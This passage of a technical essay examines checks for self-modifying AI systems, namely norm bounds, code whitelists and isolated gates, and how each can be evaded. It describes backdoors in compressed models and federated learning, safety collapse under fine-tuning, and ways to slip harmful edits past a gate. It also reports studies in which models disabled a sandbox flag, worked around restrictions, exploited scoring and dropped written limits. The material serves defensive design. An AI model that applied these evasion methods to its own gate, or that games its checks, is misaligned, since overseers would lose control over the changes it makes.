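Each entry of this matrix is one number from *d* times one number from *z*, divided by the squared norm of *z*. The norm of the edit is ‖*d*‖ / ‖*z*‖, so an input with a large norm needs only a small edit.

Suppose *z* is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the scores are 5 and 3, a margin of 2. Lowering one score by 1 and raising the other by 1 produces a tie, and anything slightly larger changes the answer. So *d* is (−1, 1), and the edit is

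```text
-0.06   -0.08
 0.06    0.08
```

The change has a norm of √2 / 10, or about 0.14. If the weight matrix has a norm of 30, the change's norm is less than 0.5% of that.

The margin and the Lipschitz constant give a lower bound equal to this number. The Lipschitz constant for this layer is 10, the length of its input, because changing the weights by one unit can change the scores by at most 10. The bound is therefore 2 / (√2 × 10), or about 0.14. No shorter edit can change this answer, but a slightly longer one can.

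Calculating the smallest edit to an earlier layer requires working backwards from the desired scores through all the later layers. This is possible only if those layers are invertible near the current input. They often aren't, and for language models Evans and Tanner use an approximation. In a five-layer test network, the smallest edit that changed one answer had a norm of 0.421 in the first layer but only 0.104 in the fourth. When they searched for small edits by training one layer at a time, the smallest they found in the fourth layer had a norm of 0.110, and no edit below the calculated minimum changed the answer. Letting several layers change at once can lower the minimum but not raise it.

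### Edits that leave most inputs alone

The rows of the example edit are all multiples of (6, 8), so the edit is a matrix of rank one. It affects an input only to the extent that the input points along *z*. The input (3, 4) gets half the change in scores, and (8, −6), at right angles to *z*, gets none. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, such an edit has no effect along 999 independent directions. More generally, an edit that changes the answers to *k* inputs needs a rank of at most *k*. A behavioural test can easily miss a rank-one edit like the example, because the test detects nothing unless one of its inputs resembles *z*.

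Changing the output for one input while keeping the output for a similar input fixed requires a larger edit, because the edit can use only the part of *z* at right angles to the protected input. If that part has a length of 1 instead of 10, the smallest edit is ten times as large, about 1.4. A norm bound therefore makes it fairly hard to single out one ordinary input among many similar ones, but it gives less protection to unusual inputs.

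The margin bound can also be very cautious. Evans and Tanner tested a classifier on an image with a margin of 2.55 and an estimated constant of about 564. By the bound, no weight change shorter than 0.0032 could alter the answer. They then pruned the network by setting more and more of its weights to zero, and the answer changed only when the weights had moved by 0.091, nearly 29 times as far. A shorter change in a different direction might still have altered the answer, so this doesn't show that a radius of 0.09 would have been safe.

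They had trained that classifier to contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, that would appear only after pruning. In a similar experiment, the trigger was a white square in the corner of an image. With the square added, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 10% of images before compression, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, and for 96% after a mild compression of the last layer. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. People usually regard compression as harmless, and a gate that tested the original model and then approved the compressed one for being close to it would have let the backdoor through. Testing the compressed model would have revealed the backdoor only if the test cases included images with the white square.

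### The same behaviour at a different distance

The examples so far use distance to measure how much a network has changed, but many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. In a ReLU network, for example, each unit replaces a negative result with zero. A unit with one incoming weight *u* and one outgoing weight *v* contributes *v* × max(0, *u* × *x*) for an input *x*. With *u* = 2 and *v* = 3, an input of 1 gives 6. With *u* = 20 and *v* = 0.3, it also gives 6, and the two versions give the same output for every other input as well. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes the same operation for whole layers, where multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the function unchanged.

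The distance between the two versions of the unit is √(18² + 2.7²), or about 18.2, so a gate with a limit of 1 would reject the move from one to the other even though the unit's output stays the same. That error is only wasteful, but the gate makes a more dangerous one if the system starts from the rescaled version. Doubling the unit's output by changing *v* requires a change of 3 when *v* is 3, which the gate rejects, but only 0.3 when *v* is 0.3, which it accepts.

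A self-modifying system could reach the rescaled version without breaking any rule. Some gates accept a large change if the result passes a full behavioural test, then use that result as the new anchor for measuring later changes. A rescaled network passes every test the original passed, with the same margins. If the gate re-estimates the Lipschitz constant at the new anchor, it should detect that behaviour is now ten times as sensitive to *v* and shrink the radius to match. A gate that keeps its old radius would permit changes with ten times the effect.

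*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this symmetry to show that rescaling can make the region around a network as sharp as one likes without changing the function the network computes. This challenges a popular explanation of why networks perform well on new data, which is that good networks sit in flat regions, where small weight changes hardly affect the error.

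One fix is to measure something that rescaling doesn't change. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) does this by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output and comparing the lists of products. In the example, the product is 6 in both versions, so the distance is zero. The paper proves that the output changes by at most the sum of the differences between these products, multiplied by the largest input value or by 1, whichever is larger. The proof requires that no weight changes sign.

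A network with ten layers of 100 units has about 10²⁰ paths, too many for any gate to list. Gonon and colleagues have a quick method that gives the exact distance when every weight shrinks or stays the same, as in pruning. For other changes, the method can underestimate the distance, so a gate using it could accept a change it should reject. They also prove an upper limit that a gate could use, but they haven't tested how far it exceeds the true distance. Their theory doesn't cover attention, a central component of today's language models.

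Like rescaling, renumbering the robot controller's 12 internal units, with all their weights, offsets and time constants, leaves its behavior unchanged. There are 479,001,600 such arrangements of the same controller, and the gate would measure a large distance between most of them.

### Three norms and a 12 × 12 matrix

The choice of norm matters too. The table compares three edits to the controller's 144 internal weights, all with the same L2 norm.

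| Edit | L2 norm | Largest entry | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| one weight by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| every weight by 0.0083, all upwards | 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.1 |
| every weight by 0.0083, up and down in a balanced pattern | 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.029 |

A limit of 0.01 on the largest entry rejects the single-weight edit and accepts the other two. Yet if all twelve units are active at a level of 1, the single-weight edit changes the input of one unit by 0.1, while the uniform upward edit changes the inputs of all twelve by 0.1 each. The small changes add up because they all have the same sign. In the balanced pattern they largely cancel, and only the spectral norm reflects this. Of the three norms, it gives the most information about a single layer, but it takes more computation and, like the others, changes under rescaling.

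A limit on the largest entry is still useful against concentrated edits. Studies from 2026 found hidden behaviours that need very few altered weights, about 0.0002% of them in one model that Tanveer (2026) examined in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*. Tanveer compared that model with the original and found a large outlier, the kind of change that a limit on single entries would catch. A gate can easily apply two or three norms at once, since they take little compute compared with running the model.

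### How far fine-tuning moves a model before safety fails

Further training, or fine-tuning, can make a language model comply with harmful requests if it moves the weights too far. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports an experiment that shifted the weights of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model in random directions. The model stayed as safe as before near its original weights. Beyond a certain distance, its safety collapsed abruptly, although it still wrote fluently. The paper calls the safe region a "safety basin" and reports that larger models have wider ones.

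Testing a model with random parameter changes probably overestimates how far it can move in a harmful direction and stay safe. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model stays safe after large shifts along the direction in which safety training had moved it, but only after small shifts along harmful directions perpendicular to it. A single norm bound for all directions therefore has to be small enough for the harmful ones, which may block most useful training.

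In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed one run in which they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples. They also trained another copy on harmful examples and used the difference in weights as a "danger direction". They then measured how far the harmless training moved the model along that direction, while a separate model scored the safety of its answers.

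At first the weights drifted quickly, from 0 to 6.0 along the danger direction, while the safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. Movement along a "safety direction", obtained in a similar way, stayed near zero throughout.

The total distance can't be less than the distance along any one direction, so a limit somewhat below 6 would have stopped this run before the collapse, which supports using norm bounds. The measurement is about as precise as any in the recent literature, but it comes from one model and one set of examples. Another direction might do the same damage over a shorter distance, and the number 6.0 has no meaning for a model with differently scaled weights.

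The harm a small parameter change can do also depends on the starting model. *LoX* (2025) gave several models different amounts of safety training, then fine-tuned them on the same school mathematics problems. Afterwards, harmful requests succeeded 33% of the time against the model trained on 22,500 safety examples and 15% against the one trained on 65,600. A norm bound that suits one starting model may therefore be too large for another, even if both have the same architecture and pass the same tests before fine-tuning.

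*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that a small parameter distance can in principle be misleading. It cites a finding that removing a particular 3% of the weights destroys a model's safety, while removing a similar share elsewhere leaves its abilities intact. Training on an unrelated task starts out almost at right angles to the directions that safety is sensitive to, so its first steps look harmless. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the model and the task, safety still degrades within the region around the aligned model that people would normally trust. The proof doesn't establish how often real training runs meet those conditions, but Wang and colleagues observed steady drift in a run on harmless data.

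### Clipping updates from strangers

Norm limits have been used against deliberate attacks for longest in federated learning, where many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages their updates. Any participant may be malicious, so the server can clip the updates, shrinking any whose norm exceeds a limit, much as projection does.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested limits on the norm of each update to a classifier for handwritten digits, with data from 3,383 people and 30 participants in each round. One of the 30 was an attacker who knew the limit and wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a norm below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but the attack still worked with a limit of 5. Adding a little random noise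 to the weights then helped.

Much of this result came from averaging, since an update of norm 3 from one of 30 participants moves the shared model by only 0.1. Honest participants also had correctly labelled 7s from the same writers, so their updates counteracted the attacker's. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) removed that advantage for the defence by targeting rare inputs of which only the attacker had examples, and it answered yes to the earlier paper's question. This fits the calculation by Evans and Tanner, in which the smallest parameter changes are enough to alter a model's behaviour on unusual inputs without disturbing others.

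The right limit depends on how large benign updates are, which varies during training. *RoFL* (2021) ties the limit to the median norm of the updates in each round. With a limit of 1.5 times the median, none of the three attack strategies it compared succeeded. At 15 times the median, backdoor attacks often worked, while attacks that only tried to ruin the model needed a limit of about 30 times the median. Too tight a limit slowed learning from benign updates. Limiting an update's largest entry stopped standard backdoors about as well as limiting its L2 norm.

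In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a stronger attacker, who knows the defence, its settings and every honest update before sending anything. On a standard image task with 20 participants, a single such attacker got past every norm limit that still allowed the model to learn properly. The backdoor worked 90% of the time, compared with 99.6% without any defence, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed normal.

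This is consistent with the earlier successes, because the attacker made up a larger share of the participants, knew more and faced a different task. Few real attackers can see everyone else's updates, but a gate for self-modification should still be designed for the pessimistic case, since its proposer may learn the limit from a few hundred verdicts.

Some later defences use two limits. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, studied networks without a central server, in which each participant averages its own update with those of its neighbours. A single limit worked badly in a network of 60 participants, 10% of them malicious. With a limit of 0.05, the models didn't learn at all. At 0.25, the attack still succeeded 40% of the time and accuracy fell, and at 1, the attack worked nearly as well as with no defence.

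Syros and colleagues then set a limit of 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1 for a participant's own. After 200 rounds, the attack never succeeded and accuracy was 96%, about one percentage point lower than without clipping. The attackers knew less than the one in *Hammer and Anvil*, so the defence may do worse against an attacker like that one. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) also uses two limits, the median and the minimum of the updates' norms, on the reasoning that a malicious update clipped only to the median may still outweigh many honest ones.

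A self-modifying system could copy the idea of setting looser limits for more trusted changes, for example by allowing ordinary training on approved data to move the weights further than an update rule the proposer has just written. It is harder to copy the way federated servers compare each update with those of an honest majority and then dilute it by averaging, because a self-modifying system usually has only one proposer. It therefore has no median to compare an update with, and an accepted change takes effect at full strength.

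### What the difference in weights reveals

A norm reduces the difference between the candidate's weights and the anchor's to one number, which discards nearly all the information in that difference. Forensic methods are meant to use more of it.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger phrase of a backdoored language model without running the model. The method measures how strongly the fine-tuning change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. These values alone are weak evidence, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its normal range across several clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the token that stood out most was part of the trigger. This result is very unlikely to be due to chance, since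 one of the models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Norms were much less informative. Clean fine-tuning moved the weights by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their original norm, and two backdoored models had moved less than a typical clean one in every part that Khilar compared. An upper limit loose enough for ordinary fine-tuning would have accepted both. Khilar tried several rules that chose which layers to examine by the size of their changes, and found easy ways around nearly all of them. The remaining rule selects the same layers every time, regardless of the suspect model's norms.

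That rule also fails when the attacker knows enough. In one set of 16 models, it identified no triggers. In another test, an attacker who knew the formula avoided detection without weakening the backdoor or reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. The main experiments cover only one artificial task and models with up to half a billion parameters. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only slightly better than chance at 7 billion.

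Finding a trace of a backdoor in the weights doesn't mean finding the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A gate that detects such a trace should therefore discard the candidate rather than try to repair it.

False alarms are another problem. Tanveer's scanner, which combines weight comparison with tests of behaviour, labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. The "backdoored" label was reliable in this small sample, but the scanner cleared no models, so a gate that required clearance would have rejected all 22.

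Khilar summarises three results from cryptographers showing that some backdoors evade every such method. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors in certain two-layer networks that no efficient inspector can detect, even with access to all the weights, if some standard mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to pretrained image models. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, for a class of deeper networks, even an inspector with unlimited computing power would fail.

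All three results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only supply training data is more limited. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that training can't install a trigger that is hard to learn, and that an inspector can reconstruct any trigger that training can install. A self-modification proposer that writes a learning rule or chooses training examples is closer to Kaneko's case. One that edits the weights itself, as some current systems do, has the kind of access that the impossibility results assume, so it makes sense to restrict direct edits more tightly than training.

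### What a bound still prevents

The argument against norm bounds is strongest when somebody is searching for the smallest harmful change, but most harmful changes don't come about that way. Even a crude limit blocks an update function that uses a step size of 10 instead of 0.01. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) makes the related point that safety basins have sharp edges, so one large step can take a model from safe to unsafe, while many small steps may stay inside the basin and give the other tests a chance to detect a problem.

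Limits also keep training stable. Fenaux and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by training the shared model further on a small set of trusted data. The method needs large steps at first, and without a limit the gradients often grew until they destroyed the weights. Clipping the gradients fixed this, and the method then removed weakly installed backdoors.

Limiting the size of a parameter change also leaves an attacker fewer options, because the attacks that succeed against tight limits require more knowledge or rarer targets. It can help with later repair too, since Fenaux and colleagues found that further training on trusted data removes small malicious changes more easily than large ones.

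They combined this repair with filters that reject or shrink unusual updates, so that the filter handles large changes and the repair handles small ones. Their three best combinations withstood every attack they tried, including those by the attacker who knew everything. One of these used FLAME, a filter that clips updates to the median norm, among other steps. Two attackers among 20 participants defeated FLAME on its own, and a single attacker defeated the repair when it was used without a filter.

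## Using the three checks together on one change

The whitelist, the determinism check and the norm bound address different problems, as do the filter and the repair that Fenaux and colleagues combined. Some harmful changes still pass all three checks, and in the robot controller, changing a single number is enough.

### A constant that changes from 1 to 50

Suppose the controller's code ends with this line, where `output` applies the 24 output weights to the activity of the internal units:

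```python
return 1.0 * output(weights, units)
```

The proposer replaces `1.0` with `50.0`. The syntax tree keeps its shape and constants are on the whitelist, so the AST check passes. Both test runs produce the same forces, so the determinism check passes. None of the 240 parameters has changed, so the distance from the anchor is zero and the norm check passes. But a force of 0.2 has become a force of 10, and unless something else caps the force, the robot will probably leave its safe path almost immediately.

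The norm bound fails here because the gate calculated the safe radius for the old code. Under the new code, the robot may hit an obstacle even with the anchor's own weights, in which case no radius is safe. A weight change that used to alter the force by 0.001 also now alters it by 0.05. If this made the path fifty times as sensitive, the safe radius would shrink from 0.0073 to about 0.00015, even if the margin stayed the same.

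The proposer could get the same behaviour by multiplying the 24 output weights by 50. If each weight has magnitude 0.5, this moves the parameters by about 120, more than 16,000 times the permitted radius, so the gate rejects it. The gate's decision therefore depends on whether the proposer puts the factor of 50 in the weights or in the code.

Something similar has already happened with a limit on the number of parameters. One task in *Infinity Machine* was to build the smallest network that could add two ten-digit numbers. A proposer "reached one parameter" in two and a half minutes by turning four weights into Python constants. Under stricter counting, which included constants that act as weights, the network had five. The proposers disclosed the loophole when asked about risks in their work.

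### Keeping the radius valid

The gate can recompute the radius after every change to the code that turns weights into behaviour:

```text
the candidate changes this code:
    keep the weights at the anchor
    run the new code on every test case and measure the margin m
    the robot hits an obstacle or m is zero          -> reject
    estimate the Lipschitz constant L for the new code
    set r = m / L and store r with a hash of the code

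the candidate changes the weights:
    the code's hash differs from the stored one      -> reject
    the distance from the anchor is more than r      -> reject
```

The fiftyfold change would most likely fail at the first rejection. Scrivens used 300 trials to estimate the constant, which would take about two minutes if each trial took as long as a thorough simulation. The norm bound therefore loses its main advantage, speed, whenever the code changes.

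The gate could also require each candidate to change either code or weights, but not both. This rule alone wouldn't stop the fiftyfold change, which alters only code. But it would make the tests easier to interpret, because the weights stay fixed while the gate tests new code, and the code stays fixed while the gate measures distance.

The rule also has to cover changes that the gate approves in parallel. Suppose one candidate's code doubles the controller's output and another candidate's weights raise it by 50%. Each may be safe with the current version, but activating both would triple the output. An approval should therefore lapse as soon as any other change takes effect.

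A stricter design freezes the code that reads the weights and lets the system change only its update function. The radius then stays valid, and the gate can evaluate any update function by the weights it produces. This suits a controller with 240 parameters, but the system can never improve the controller's structure.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) treats every code change as large. The paper describes SEA, a coding agent with a frozen language model, a small set of adjustable parameters and an editable harness. The distance between two versions is the usual norm of the parameter difference, plus 1 for any change to the harness. On the robot controller's scale, 1 is 137 times the permitted radius, so every code change would fail the distance check and need a test of its behaviour. SEA estimates the effect of harness changes from the rewards it earns.

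### Weights and text that act as instructions

The opposite problem arises when permitted code treats weights as instructions:

```python
def act(weights, x):
    for w in weights:
        if w < 0:
            x = x * 50
        else:
            x = x + w
    return x
```

For an input of 1 and weights of (0.001, 0.002), this function returns 1.003. If the first weight changes to −0.001, the function returns 50.002. The code contains only a loop, a comparison and arithmetic, so most whitelists would accept it, and it gives the same result on every run. The weight moved by 0.002, well inside a radius of 0.0073. Because the code didn't change, the gate could have detected the jump only when it approved this code and calculated the radius.

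Random trials near the anchor would probably reveal the jump, because small changes often push one of these weights below zero. A function that multiplies by 50 only when twenty particular weights are all negative is much harder to catch. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, a random trial has about a one-in-a-million chance of making all twenty negative.

A stricter whitelist could forbid comparisons that involve weights. The gate would then have to track the weights through the program, since code can copy a weight to another variable and compare that instead. Even without comparisons, code can turn a tiny change in a weight into a large one by multiplying the weight by a million, so the gate would still need a Lipschitz constant.

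The system in *Infinity Machine* may edit its own prompts and a "playbook" of lessons from earlier runs. A new sentence in a prompt can change what a language model does without changing any code or weights. None of the three checks is useful for such a change, so the gate has to test how the whole system behaves with the new text.

If the new weights return to the gate in a file saved with pickle, Python's format for saved objects, loading that file can run code. The gate for the robot controller should therefore accept only a plain list of 240 numbers.

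### Why the miss rates don't multiply

Suppose each check misses 10% of unsafe changes. If the misses were independent, the three together would miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if the same 10% gets past every check, the three together also miss 10%. The combined rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%, depending on how much the misses overlap.

Two checks sometimes miss violations almost independently. In Bao and colleagues' gate for GPU kernels, running the code caught 55% of violations and analysing it caught 83%. If the misses were independent, the two together would catch 1 − 0.45 × 0.17, or 92%, which matches the measured result. The figures probably would not have matched if someone had selected the kernels for their ability to pass both checks.

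A proposer that receives verdicts can select for changes that pass the checks. Suppose each check independently passes one random variation in ten. Passing all three at once then takes about 1,000 tries. If the gate reports which check failed, the proposer can fix the syntax first, keep that part, and then work on the determinism check and the norm bound. This takes about ten tries per check, or 30 in total.

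A gate that returns only "accepted" or "rejected" slows this search down, but it also withholds error messages that would help an honest proposer repair rejected code. One compromise is to explain syntax errors in full but withhold exact distances and test inputs.

Checks can also miss the same error when no one is trying to defeat them. In one run of *Infinity Machine*, an agent set up a search for smaller sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that sort any list of a given length. The record low for 31 inputs was 180 comparisons. The agent reversed the ends of the scoring scale, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364.

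Three safeguards failed to catch the mistake. The system ran the scoring program on cases with known answers, a separate agent wrote 23 files intended to cheat it, and another checked the final network without access to the scoring program. All three tested whether the program recognised valid networks, not whether it gave better networks higher scores. The mistake did no harm because the search found no network with 179 comparisons.

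Adding error rates is safer than multiplying them. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. Sengupta uses this to limit wrong acceptances over an endless series of changes. For a total error budget of δ₀, the *k*-th accepted change may use

δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 × *k* × ln²(*k* + 1)),

and these amounts add up to δ₀ however long the series continues. With a budget of 5%, the first change gets 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth about 0.03%. Later changes therefore need much stronger evidence.

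The budget limits the chance of accepting a change that makes the agent perform worse by more than a set tolerance. It covers safety only to the extent that the reward measures it. Sengupta also leaves open whether the statistical guarantees hold when the agent being tested produces the candidate changes and influences the data.

### The order of the checks and changes after approval

Fast checks should come first to save time, but the order also matters for safety. The whitelist check has to come before any testing, because hostile code can do damage the first time it runs. The norm check has to come after the last step that changes the weights.

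Many ordinary steps can alter a candidate, such as reformatting the code, shrinking the weight change with a projection, or retraining the network before installing it. SEA automatically repairs edits that don't apply cleanly, for example by removing stray formatting marks around the code. If a gate checks the code before such a repair, the repaired program may contain constructs that the gate didn't check. A candidate may also rewrite its own source file during the first test run, so the gate later installs a different file from the one it parsed.

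The gate can prevent both problems by hashing the candidate before the whitelist check and comparing that hash with the hash of what it is about to activate. The hash should cover the code, weights, configuration files and interpreter version. If the candidate is a learning rule, its weights don't exist until the test run ends, so the gate has to add them to the hash at that point. If anything changes after that, even harmlessly, the candidate must repeat all three checks.

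The gate should accept a candidate only if `distance <= 0.0073` is true, rather than reject it if `distance > 0.0073` is true. The two rules differ when a candidate returns "not a number" for one weight. The distance is then also "not a number", and both comparisons are false in Python, so the second rule accepts the candidate. The determinism check doesn't catch this, because both runs return identical bits.

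*User-Guided Evolution* (Dong, Tinnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates approving a change from using it. Users ask for changes to an application in ordinary language, and a coding agent writes them in a sandbox that can't modify the running application, the component that approves changes or the store of approved versions. The system stores each approved version with the evidence from its tests, and activates only stored versions. It can also return to an earlier version, though this doesn't undo an email already sent or data already overwritten.

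In a trial with an email program and 28 requests, the system rejected all 5 adversarial requests and all 10 infeasible ones. It implemented 12 of the other 13, and 10 of those changes worked as the user had asked. Five adversarial requests are too few to estimate how often a hostile one would succeed. The two unsatisfactory changes show that a sealed record guarantees only that the running version is the one that was tested, not that it does what the user asked.

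### Why the system must not be able to write to the gate

Suppose the gate is in a file that the system may edit, and contains the line `limit = 0.0073`. Changing the number to `7.3` leaves the weights and the structure of the syntax tree unchanged, and the code still gives the same results on every run. All three checks therefore accept the edit, and the norm bound then allows weight changes a thousand times as large.

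Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, state a general version of this problem, which they call "no internal hard invariants". They consider programs that contain a complete description of themselves and can modify any part. For any safety rule inside such a program, some sequence of modifications can overwrite it. An evaluator inside the program can't reliably block those modifications, because an earlier modification can replace the evaluator. A rule can be permanent only if something outside the program, which the program can't modify, enforces it.

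They also describe how a program can replace the code it uses to modify itself without breaking. It first stores the new code as unused data, then redirects execution to it, and finally overwrites the old code. The program works after each step, so a gate that tests only whether the next version works would accept all three.

The theorem behind this result is too strong as stated. If it were true, every program of this kind could turn into any other program, but a program whose modification step always returns the current version never changes. The proof replaces the modification step with one that tries every possibility and the evaluator with one that accepts everything. It therefore shows only that a self-modifying program's structure doesn't protect its safety rules, not that a particular system will remove them. This still supports putting the gate outside the program, since Rice's theorem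 rules out a general method for predicting which systems would remove a rule.

An experiment from 2023 gives an early measurement of how often models bypass a restriction they can edit. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had language models improve a short program whose own job was to improve other programs. The program tested its candidates with the option `use_sandbox=True`. They generated 10,000 improved versions with each model and searched the text for `use_sandbox=False` or `exec(`, which runs text as code:

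| Model | Versions that skipped the sandbox | With a warning in the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The warning was a comment such as "DO NOT CHANGE". The rates were slightly higher with the warning, but the differences could easily be chance. When the generated code included any explanation for the change, it was a reason such as efficiency. A whitelist of node types would accept this edit too, because `True` and `False` are both constants in Python's syntax tree.

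These models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The text search would also miss a version that disabled the sandbox without using the search terms, and would count a harmless use of `exec`. But even a low rate matters in a long search, because at 0.42%, a run with 500 candidates has an 88% chance of producing at least one version that skips the sandbox.

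Selection can then make such versions more common. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce limits on the number of model calls, most programs stayed within the limits at first. The ones that exceeded them scored better, so the improvement process selected them. Revised programs also often left out the written limits for "simplification".

Newer models still often look for another way when something blocks them. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models as coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without security restrictions. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the strictest restrictions lowered the success rate from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the share of runs that stopped early hardly changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. Runs that met a network block had 10.5 refused connections on average. The researchers also read 200 restricted runs by one agent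 on two of the tasks and found that nearly all the added cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source after the restrictions blocked the usual route.

Persistence isn't necessarily misconduct. Nobody had told these agents about the restrictions, and an agent that downloads a package from a permitted server after another server refuses is just doing its task. But a proposer that keeps trying when something blocks it is also more likely to find a gap in the checks by accident.

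### Processes, containers and probes

An isolation boundary doesn't depend on the proposer's cooperation, and it has several levels. A separate process has its own memory, so a candidate can't overwrite the gate's copy of the anchor, but it can still edit the gate's files if the process runs under the gate's user account. A separate account with fewer permissions prevents that. A container adds its own view of the files and the network, but shares the operating system's kernel with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, so a candidate usually has to exploit a flaw in the virtualisation software as well to escape.

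For the robot controller, the gate could run under its own account and start each candidate in a container with no network, read-only files and one scratch directory. The candidate receives copies of the weights and the training data and returns 240 numbers. The gate then measures their distance from an anchor that the candidate has never been able to modify.

Configuration mistakes can disable any of these limits without warning, so the limits are worth testing before every run. Davidovich and colleagues describe such tests in detail. Their strictest environment sends all network traffic through a proxy that permits 205 domains, makes most directories read-only and runs the agent as an ordinary user who can't gain further privileges. Every program the agent starts inherits these limits.

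Before the agent starts, short test programs called probes try the forbidden operations. Other probes try to get around the limits, for example by starting a shell within a shell or connecting directly to an IP address. The rest confirm that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the system discards the environment and builds a new one so that the agent doesn't run with a limit missing.

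These limits prevent tampering more than they protect secrets, because the agent can still read files anywhere in the environment. Passwords and hidden test answers therefore have to stay out of the environment. The agent could also send data out through any of the 205 permitted domains that accepts uploads. The robot controller needs no network, so its gate can block every domain.

### Four current designs

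None of the four designs below combines all three checks, and none uses a whitelist of syntax nodes:

| Design | Rule on code changes | Comparison of runs | Limit on parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Infinity Machine* | only certain files may change | scores on two sets of tasks | none, frozen model |
| *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues | agent code may change, evaluation stays fixed | scores on tasks | none, frozen model |
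| SEA, by Sengupta | changes must pass a statistical test | old and new versions with matching seeds | norm bound on a small adapter |
| *Permission Denied*, by Davidovich and colleagues | no gate for self-modification | none | none |

*Infinity Machine* has the most explicit separation between the system and its gate. Its protected kernel contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budgets and the gate. The system may change only files outside the kernel, at most twelve at a time, and the gate rejects a candidate if any byte of a protected file differs. This whitelist of files would allow the change from 1 to 50 if the controller's code were in an editable file.

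A candidate that passes the file check has to perform about as well as the current version on two sets of tasks, and may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run. This part of the gate could catch the fiftyfold change, because it measures behaviour. But the gate has evaluated only one change that the system derived from its own experience. The candidate scored 0.944 on one set, against 0.927 for the current version, and both scored 1.000 on the other. The gate rejected the candidate because it cost 2.02 times as much to run. One rejection based on cost is no evidence of how many harmful changes the gate would accept.

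The evidence on containment is also limited. Each agent worked in a fresh sandbox without the kernel, the hidden data or any credentials. The project's author saw no escape attempts, but didn't check the records for them systematically. Proposers exploited badly designed scoring four times, usually within one round. In two of those cases, they had mentioned the exploit in their notes or answers before the author found it in the scores, so reading a proposer's notes is an easy additional check.

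In *Hyperagents*, the system can modify the part of itself that proposes changes, which makes an outside boundary especially important. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments in sandboxes with human oversight, and in the main experiments they also fixed the procedure that chooses which version to modify next. A Python whitelist would cover only part of what this system can do, because it can also run shell commands. The main results concern performance and how well improvements transfer between tasks. They show that the system can modify itself a great deal under a fixed evaluation, but they don't measure how well the sandbox would withstand an attack.

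SEA is the only one of the four with a parameter norm bound. The bound limits the parameters that set how likely the agent is to pick each of several short strategy instructions to add to its prompt. The language model's weights stay frozen. A step that is too large is projected back, much as in the robot example. For changes to the harness, SEA is designed to run the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching seeds, and to accept the new one only if a lower bound on its gain exceeds a threshold. SEA records a certificate for each decision, with the verdict and how much of the error budget the decision used.

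Matching seeds reduce the influence of luck but don't test whether results repeat. In SEA's runs on 52 programming tasks, the full set of methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, so luck could account for much of the gain. Sengupta left the test for harness changes out of these runs because it took too long, so the results provide no evidence about whether that test would stop a change like the one from 1 to 50.

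The restrictions in *Permission Denied* could surround any of the other designs. The paper's probes test the boundary itself, which gives more direct evidence than the absence of observed escapes. However, Davidovich and colleagues measured how the restrictions affect task success and cost, not how well they resist a determined attacker. Across all 89 tasks, the strictest environment lowered the success rate by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, and raised the average cost per task by 16% to 167%.

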